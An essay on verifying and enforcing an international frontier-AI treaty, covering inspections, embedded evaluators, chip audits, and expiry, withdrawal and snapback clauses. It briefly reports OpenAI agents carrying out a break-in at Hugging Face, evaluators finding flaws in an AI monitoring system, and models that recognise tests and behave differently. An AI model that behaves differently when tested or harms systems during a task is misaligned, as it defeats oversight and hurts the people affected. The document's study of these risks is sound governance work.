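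No state has requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention since it took effect in 1997. A government that demands one and finds nothing looks foolish, and its target can demand one in return. The accuser may also have to reveal how its spies learned about the site. The possibility of an inspection may have deterred some cheating, but nobody can measure that. An AI club could avoid the problem by choosing some sites at random, so that being inspected would not imply suspicion.

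A powerful state can also get the head of an inspecting body dismissed. In 2002 the United States accused José Bustani, the first director-general of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, of mismanagement and persuaded members to dismiss him by 48 votes to 7, with 43 abstentions. Bustani blamed American anger at his efforts to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. An international tribunal ruled the next year that the dismissal was unlawful, but he did not get his job back.

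### Six weeks without British testers

The British government's AI Security Institute, founded in 2023, is the nearest thing to an outside inspector of American frontier models. Its access rests on voluntary agreements with the developers (*UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, The Indian Express). Compliance was uneven from the start. By June 2024, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had shared models with the institute before release, but it was unclear whether OpenAI had (Haven 2024, *The US Government's AI Safety Gambit*).

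On 1 September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without letting the UK institute test it first. This was the first time the institute had missed pre-release testing of an Anthropic model (IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Later that month Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep their newest models from the institute until the US government had tested them. A senior American official said Washington wanted to secure its own systems before sharing the models with partners (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*). A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg (Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*).

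It is less certain that the request caused Anthropic's decision. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* links the two directly, while Mint reports only that the company appeared to have complied. The institute did not lose all access to new models, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before that model came out, a few days after Mythos 5.1.

On 11 October the Telegraph reported that Washington had reversed its request. LBC credits the reversal to lobbying by the British AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Neither the White House nor the two companies immediately commented (The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026)). The next day Narayan said that the institute was testing the latest models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The Indian Express quotes him as adding that a country reliant on someone else's technology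 had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

The interruption lasted about six weeks and probably did little harm. But Washington caused it simply by asking, even though Britain is one of its closest allies. Indonesia or Nigeria would have had much less influence to lobby with.

Becoming better at testing won't give Britain a right of entry, though expertise gives developers a reason to want British testers and may have helped to restore access. The American government's testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of what the British institute gets, and has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to the White House. In late October the British government promised its institute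 another £120 million (The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*).

Representatives of OpenAI and Anthropic told a British parliamentary committee that their companies would act on evidence from the institute or the intelligence services that a model was dangerous. OpenAI's representative said it could halt deployment or training, and Anthropic's said it would withdraw the model if the evidence was convincing (TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*). Each company would judge the evidence for itself. Both representatives also warned that they can't always switch off a model that another firm hosts.

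### Evaluators whom the developers invite

The British institute usually gets access to a model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that this is too late, because a company may use a dangerous model internally for months before selling it. Apollo, which tests AI systems for deception, wants embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with much the same access as its staff. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to host them, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same.

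OpenAI had already let outsiders examine its system for monitoring AI agents. From 21 July to 11 August, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher, whom OpenAI escorted and lent devices that never left the building. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions (CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*).

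The terms have since improved. On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its results. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo, Transluce and Goodfire. Depending on the assessment, the evaluators may see source code, training data and unfinished versions of models, and talk to the engineers (IT Pro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*). Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Their access is limited to what the project needs, but they may tell the public what the limits were. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that the arrangement falls short of what Altman promised.

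Much of this goes deeper than anything Britain has a right to see. Its weakness is that the developer picks the inspector. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* in Tom's Guide, the first embedded evaluator Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm that runs a joint business group with Anthropic and will be paid by it for the work.

Developers also worry about leaks. As late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators published, according to Reuters' sources in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (The Indian Express). Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its talks and that evaluators it already knew decide what to publish, though it reserves the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it did not seek to approve whole reports but redacts confidential information. The companies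 have also discussed barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. That would protect trade secrets, but it would be awkward in a club, where somebody has to judge whether two incumbents are keeping to the same limits.

The investigation of July's break-in at Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, shows how relying on an invitation affects investigators' work. METR and Redwood planned to spend two days at OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the attack, but needed six days over three visits. OpenAI produced a more complete set of transcripts only for the last visit, after the researchers had pointed out gaps. The researchers stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got, but said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators after serious incidents had influenced how they drafted and redacted the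 report.

A state inspector would have less reason to worry about being invited back if a treaty guaranteed its return. Apollo's right to describe what it could not see is also worth including in such a treaty, because inspectors could then report that a host had kept them out of a room.

### What an inspector can check today

| Claim by an incumbent | Can an outsider check it now? |
|---|---|
| We have no other very large data centres | Partly, from satellite images, power supply and chip sales |
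| This site holds 100,000 chips | Yes, by counting them on site |
| These chips are idle | Partly, with on-site access |
| These chips are serving customers, not training a model | Not reliably without access to code and records |
| This run used less than the permitted number of FLOP | Only if the developer's records are honest |
| This model can find software flaws | Yes, by testing it |
| This model cannot help to build a weapon | No, because a failed test may be a weak test |
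| No other copy of these weights exists | No |
| Our armed forces don't use this model for attacks | No |

Claims about physical things, such as chips, are the easiest to check. Scholefield and colleagues, quoting earlier research, describe computing power as "detectable, excludable, and quantifiable". Belfield suggests a registry that gives every advanced chip its own identifier, and random audits to confirm that chips are still where their owners say.

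He also describes a proposed way to check whether declared chips are in use. An auditor sends a cryptographic puzzle to random chips, and a chip that is busy with something else will respond late. Suppose an incumbent claims that 100,000 chips are idle during an agreed pause, but 5,000 of them are secretly training a model. If the auditor tests 60 chips, the chance that at least one is busy is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. The test doesn't reveal what a chip is computing, which protects the owner's secrets. But this also means it can't distinguish a chip serving customers from one training a forbidden model, so it works far better during a complete halt than in a club whose members may keep working. It also can't detect undeclared chips.

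Tests of the models themselves are weaker evidence. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to learn much from a test beyond the setting it was run in. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluations at Stanford, said in the same report that tests become less accurate as systems grow more complex. A test can still prove that an incumbent's model has crossed a prohibited threshold.

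### Inspectors chosen by lot

Excluded states could take turns carrying out inspections. The United Nations Convention against Corruption has a milder kind of review, in which two other parties, chosen by lot, review each state. One of the two must come from the same region, and the state can ask for a new draw at most twice. The reviewers work mostly from documents and can visit only if the state agrees. The system therefore shows that governments will accept reviewers chosen by chance, but it does not show that they would let inspectors into their laboratories.

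For AI, each willing excluded state could put a few trained people on a roster. Before an inspection, a public draw would pick five states, one from each region, whose people would join a small permanent technical staff. Holding the draw only days ahead would give an incumbent little time to threaten or bribe the chosen states. Poorer states would need help with training. A programme like the renewed partnership that Britain and Canada announced in October could provide it. The two countries will explore staff exchanges and joint evaluations (Cabinet Office, *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership*).

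Incumbents would want to reject individual inspectors, and an AI treaty must limit their power to do so. Under IAEA rules a state may refuse particular inspectors, and in 2023 Iran used that right to remove several of the agency's most experienced enrichment experts. An AI treaty could let a host reject one member of each team without giving a reason. Security clearance would pose the same problem for inspectors as for a governing board's technical advisers, so inspectors' clearances should also take effect after a fixed period unless an independent panel objects.

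Drawing inspectors at random protects secrets less well than it protects the honesty of the report, because one disloyal inspector can leak a secret but it takes a majority to dictate the report. Suppose five states are drawn at random from a roster of 60, and an incumbent has secretly bought the loyalty of ten. The chance that it controls at least three of the five is only about 3%. But if a rival had bought those ten to steal secrets, it would need just one of them on the team, and the chance of getting at least one is about 61%. Drawing one state from each region would limit ten bought states in the same region to a single seat, but that inspector could still leak secrets.

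Rotating inspectors should therefore decide what to check and watch the checking, without handling the weights or the code. Nuclear researchers have worked on a similar problem for decades, and have developed "information barriers", devices that measure a warhead but display only whether it matches the owner's declaration. From 2007 Britain and Norway developed one together, to find out whether a state without nuclear weapons could help verify the dismantling of a warhead. In a 2009 exercise, Norwegians played the nuclear state and British officials played the inspectors, with a radioactive source in place of a warhead. No country has yet used such a device to confirm the dismantling of real warheads under a treaty.

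The AI equivalent of a warhead inspection would use a sealed computer at the incumbent's site, with software that both sides had examined in advance. The computer would load the model, run tests chosen by the inspectors, and report only whether the model stayed below the agreed limit. The inspectors would have to be sure that the incumbent had not tampered with the machine or loaded a weaker model, and the incumbent would have to be sure that the results revealed nothing else. The sealed computer could hide the weights from the inspectors quite well, but it would not solve another problem: some models, unlike warheads, can recognise a test and behave differently during it. The inspectors would therefore also need records of how the incumbent used the model day to day, and those are the records a government would least like to share.

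## Expiry dates, dissolution triggers and withdrawal

Inspectors lose access to sites when the treaty that admits them ends, as American and Russian inspectors did when New START expired. A fixed expiry date would end a frontier AI agreement on a known day unless its members renewed it. A trigger clause would change or end it when a stated event occurred. A withdrawal clause would let one member leave while the others carried on. Excluded states might want all three provisions, because a permanent agreement could keep them waiting indefinitely for promised benefits, but ending the agreement may suit the strongest member best.

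### What a 25-year term bought

The United States proposed a permanent Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1965, and the Soviet Union did the same in 1967. America's European allies objected, as Onderco recounts in *Networked Nonproliferation*. German officials feared that the treaty would hold back their industry, and an Italian delegate warned against locking future generations in an "iron corset". Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically, with a right to leave on six months' notice. The Soviet Union refused to make leaving that easy, and the negotiators settled on a 25-year term.

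Governments often limit how long an agreement lasts because they can't tell who will gain most from it. *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) models this as a learning process in which states sign, see how the gains are divided and then renegotiate. Onderco cites Koremenos's later finding that about half of international security treaties have a limited term, which averages five years.

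Article X required a conference in 1995 to decide, by a majority of all the parties, whether to extend the treaty indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. The article did not list letting the treaty lapse as an option, so the non-nuclear states' main threat was a short extension. By then the European allies wanted a permanent treaty, and the opposition came from the Non-Aligned Movement, a large bloc of mostly developing countries that thought the nuclear powers had done too little to disarm. Some of its members preferred a "rolling" extension in fixed periods. In the "green-light" version, the treaty would need a vote to enter each new period, and in the "red-light" one, it would continue unless a majority voted to stop it.

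The United States, Britain, France and Russia lobbied governments one at a time and implied that a short extension would end nuclear trade, according to ACRONYM's *Indefinite Extension of the Non-Proliferation Treaty* (1995), a disarmament group's account of the talks. The Non-Aligned Movement tried to agree on a common position only halfway through the conference, and failed. Indefinite extension had a majority, but ACRONYM thought that as many as a third of the parties would have refused to go along without something in return. To avoid a divisive vote, the 1995 NPT Review and Extension Conference adopted three other texts alongside the extension:

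- a stronger review process, with preparatory meetings in each of the three years before every five-yearly conference;
- a set of principles, including a treaty banning nuclear tests by 1996, early talks on ending the production of fissile material for weapons, and "systematic and progressive efforts" to reduce arsenals;
- a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which Arab states describe as their reason for accepting the extension, according to UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

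Of the 178 states taking part, 174 raised no formal objection to the extension. The American ambassador, Thomas Graham, said that the extension was legally binding and the principles only "politically binding". The principles called for the nuclear powers to show "utmost restraint" until a test ban took effect. China tested a bomb four days after the decision and told its critics that it was exercising utmost restraint. In June, France announced up to eight more tests.

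Negotiators finished the test-ban treaty on time in 1996, but it has never entered into force, partly because the United States and China have not ratified it. There is no treaty on fissile material and no Middle East zone. NPT members agreed in the 2010 Review Conference's *Final Document* (2010) that the Middle East resolution would stay valid until its goals were achieved, but they have not agreed on a final document since.

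At the 2015 NPT review conference, the United States blocked consensus over a proposed conference on the Middle East zone, and in 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026). Diplomats told the association that in May 2026 the United States insisted on language faulting Iran, while Iran objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The conference's president saw no consensus and never put the text forward. The drafters had already dropped a direct call for Washington and Moscow to negotiate a successor to New START, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026).

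Russia's Foreign Ministry did not consider the lack of a document from the Non-Proliferation Treaty conference a tragedy, according to РИА Новости's *МИД не считает трагедией отсутствие документа на конференции по ДНЯО* (2026). The treaty remains in force whether or not its members agree, so the nuclear powers lose little when a conference fails.

The non-nuclear states could use the end of the 25-year term as leverage only once, and they gave it up for promises that carried no penalty for breaking them. A rolling extension of 25 years would have given them another decision in 2020. That might not have helped them much, since most of them also rely on the treaty to keep their neighbours from building the bomb and would have hesitated to put it at risk. They might have done better to demand that the nuclear powers keep at least one promise, such as a halt to testing, before the extension took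 effect.

### A penalty that a veto cannot stop

In 2015 Iran agreed to limit its nuclear programme in return for relief from UN sanctions. Other governments wanted to be able to restore the sanctions if Iran cheated, but Russia or China could have vetoed any new ones. Resolution 2231 solved this with the "snapback", which the United Nations' *Security Council Debates Iran Nuclear Programme amid Dispute over ‘Snapback’ Sanctions* describes:

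1. Any participant in the deal notifies the Security Council of "significant non-performance" by another.
2. The notice starts a 30-day clock.
3. During those 30 days the Council can vote to continue the sanctions relief. Like any such resolution, this needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto.
4. If the Council doesn't adopt the resolution in time, the old sanctions return automatically.

To stop sanctions from returning, the accused state needs a resolution to pass. Russia therefore could not use its veto to protect Iran, but France could have used its own to ensure the sanctions returned. Russia and China accepted this in advance, when all fifteen Security Council members voted in favour (UN Security Council, 2015).

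Britain, France and Germany triggered the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran on 28 August 2025. On 19 September the resolution to keep the sanctions relief got four votes, with nine against and two abstentions, according to the United Nations' *UN / IRAN SNAPBACK*. A second attempt a week later failed by the same margin, and the sanctions returned on 27 September. Resolution 2231 was due to expire on 18 October, so the three governments would have lost the snapback mechanism if they had waited another month.

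Russia and China, which say the snapback was invalid, could not stop the sanctions but have hampered enforcement. The Council has been unable to agree on a chair for the sanctions committee, which therefore cannot meet, according to Tehran Times' *End of the ‘unipolar order’* (2026). In September 2026 the two countries vetoed a one-year extension for the expert panel meant to monitor the sanctions, as NDTV's *Russia, China Veto US Proposal At UN On Iran Sanctions Monitoring* (2026) reports. Even before the veto, the Council had not approved the panel's members.

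The snapback also did not bring Iran back into compliance. UN inspectors have been unable to check its stockpile of highly enriched uranium since Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025. The snapback made a penalty almost certain, but the penalty was too small, since the UN sanctions probably added little to the heavy sanctions the United States already had on Iran.

The snapback's only penalty was sanctions on Iran, a weaker state, even though Iran was a participant and could also file a complaint. When the United States left the deal in 2018, Iran could respond only by dropping its own commitments. Russia and China gave up their vetoes over a penalty on another state, which is much easier than accepting an automatic penalty on themselves.

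An AI treaty could use the same device against the incumbents. If enough excluded states complained, an incumbent's permission to import advanced chips would lapse after 30 days unless a double majority voted to keep it. The treaty would have to prevent frivolous complaints. If any one of 100 states could complain, and each had a 1% chance per year of doing so frivolously, the chance of at least one frivolous complaint would be 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63% a year. Requiring ten complainants from three regions would make them much rarer.

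### Who declares that AGI has arrived

Forethought's draft treaty sets interim arrangements, which the members must replace with definitive ones within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. Intelsat's founders also began with interim terms, and the United States lost its majority in the talks that followed. But the draft doesn't specify what happens if the members fail to agree on definitive arrangements. If the interim terms simply continued, the United States would keep its 52% of the votes and could block any amendment.

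An expert committee would decide "if necessary" when AGI had arrived. The draft does not specify who appoints the experts. Their appointment isn't on its list of major decisions, so it would apparently need only a simple majority, which the United States has on its own. The United States could then choose the experts whose decision would start the time limit on its own privileges, or decide that no committee was necessary.

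Forethought's definition of AGI covers essentially all economically useful work, so an incumbent could also easily dispute whether AGI had been reached. An AI that had automated most research but could not repair a roof might not qualify, although it would already have given its owner a decisive lead. The five years that follow are also long enough for the computing needed for a given capability to fall by a factor of 243, at the rate MIRI's draft treaty assumes.

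Microsoft and OpenAI faced a similar problem in their commercial partnership. In October 2025 they agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI, because the declaration would affect Microsoft's rights.

A numerical measure would leave less room for argument, but it can go out of date. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Suppose a treaty takes effect when the best model has a horizon of 16 hours, and its trigger is 160 hours, or about a month of work. If the horizon doubles every four months, a model will reach the trigger after about 13 months, but evaluators using the same tasks won't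 be able to tell. They would need harder tasks before then, and an incumbent could dispute whether the new tasks measured the same thing as the old ones.

The September appeal published by the President of the Republic of Finland would use a capability threshold only to convene states. It doesn't specify the threshold or who would judge whether a model had crossed it. A mistake would matter less here, since a false alarm would lead only to an unnecessary meeting.

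The treaty could reduce the incumbent's control by treating the line as crossed unless the experts certified each year that it had not been. An incumbent that kept committee seats empty, as the United States did with the WTO's Appellate Body, would then trigger the countdown instead of preventing it. A fixed date is a useful backstop because nobody has to declare it, but 2045 is too late to protect anyone if AGI arrives in the 2030s.

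### The right to leave

A party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty may leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardised its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in January 2003 and tested a nuclear weapon in October 2006. A short notice period gives other states little time to react.

The Paris Agreement on climate change had a longer delay. No party could give notice in the first three years, and withdrawal took effect a year after notice. Trump announced the American exit in June 2017, but it took effect only on 4 November 2020, the day after he lost the election. The United States rejoined under President Joe Biden 107 days later. The delay could not make the Trump administration carry out its climate pledge in the meantime. When Trump gave notice again in 2025, the initial three years had passed, so the exit took only one year.

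For an AI club, the notice period should at least be longer than a major training run. If a run takes four months and the treaty requires a year's notice, an incumbent could complete three runs before its duties formally ended, and it would have little reason to respect the limits on them. The treaty could reduce this risk by suspending the incumbent's permits for new runs on the day it gave notice. Excluded states could have a shorter notice period if an incumbent had stopped delivering benefits or admitting inspectors.

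### Why dissolution can reward the strongest state

Withdrawal favours incumbents, which keep their weights, chips and engineers but shed their duties. An excluded state that leaves is free to build frontier AI, but it starts years behind. Dissolving the whole agreement has the same effect. When the Quebec Agreement lapsed in 1948, the United States kept its atomic bombs and no longer needed Britain's consent to use them.

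The example of A and B shows how this affects renegotiation. The original deal is worth 100 in total, 50 to each. Suppose that when the deal expires, each state insists on at least the value of its outside option, and they split the rest evenly. For the middle row, suppose that after one year A's outside option has risen to 50 and B's has fallen to 30.

| When the deal expires | A's outside option | B's outside option | New deal for A | New deal for B |
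|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediately | 40 | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| After one year | 50 | 30 | 60 | 40 |
| After three years | 80 | 10 | 85 | 15 |

After three years, A can lawfully wait for the expiry date and collect 85, more than the 80 it would get by breaking its promise, and B would lose most of its share. An expiry date therefore helps the weaker side only if its outside option does not deteriorate. The non-nuclear states had some leverage in 1995 partly because several of them could still have built nuclear weapons. States that had abstained from frontier AI for ten years would probably be much further behind than those states were.

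A permanent agreement would avoid this, but excluded states would be stuck with a bad one. They could instead ask for a trigger that releases only them, so that if an incumbent broke its promises, they could resume development while the incumbent remained bound. That would be fairer than dissolution, but B's freedom to build would still be worth only 10 after three years.

### Changing who holds what at the end

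A trigger helps the weaker side only if it changes the outside options. One way to do this is to transfer assets automatically when the agreement ends. The custodians who hold money and model weights as security against missed benefits could hand these over, along with chips. Suppose this raised B's outside option after three years from 10 to 30 and cut A's from 80 to 60. The new deal would give A 65 and B 35, and the custodians might never have to release anything.

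The transfer works only for assets that the incumbent doesn't already control. Forethought's plan puts half of the project's computing power on the territory of founding members other than the United States, so excluded states would have no claim to it. The plan also makes the project the owner of its models but has no provision for who would inherit them if the project dissolved.

Releasing the weights could create the danger the club was meant to prevent, because every new holder could cause an accident. Excluded states would share that danger, so an incumbent might doubt that they would ever allow the release. Money and chips make a more believable threat, although chips could also help start new frontier programmes.

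Another remedy would require incumbents to delete their most advanced weights when the agreement ended. This would avoid spreading dangerous models, but inspectors couldn't rule out a hidden copy, and the engineers could train a replacement faster than they trained the original. Deletion would help only if the weights had never left hardware that several governments controlled, and even then it would set incumbents back only by months.

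The most promising remedy may be a penalty that takes effect without a vote. The Netherlands, Japan and other suppliers could each pass a law that automatically ends export licences for any incumbent that leaves the club or lets it dissolve without a successor. Governments would then not have to make the decision during a crisis, when Washington could threaten each one separately. A parliament could still repeal its law under pressure, but it would have to do so publicly.

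The penalty must also grow with the temptation. A fixed fine that deterred A at first would fail after a breakthrough like the one in the earlier example. A deposit set at a share of the incumbent's AI revenue, topped up every quarter, would track the temptation better. It would still lag behind a sudden jump in capability, since revenue rises only once the company sells the new system. A government planning to use the system in secret might never sell it.
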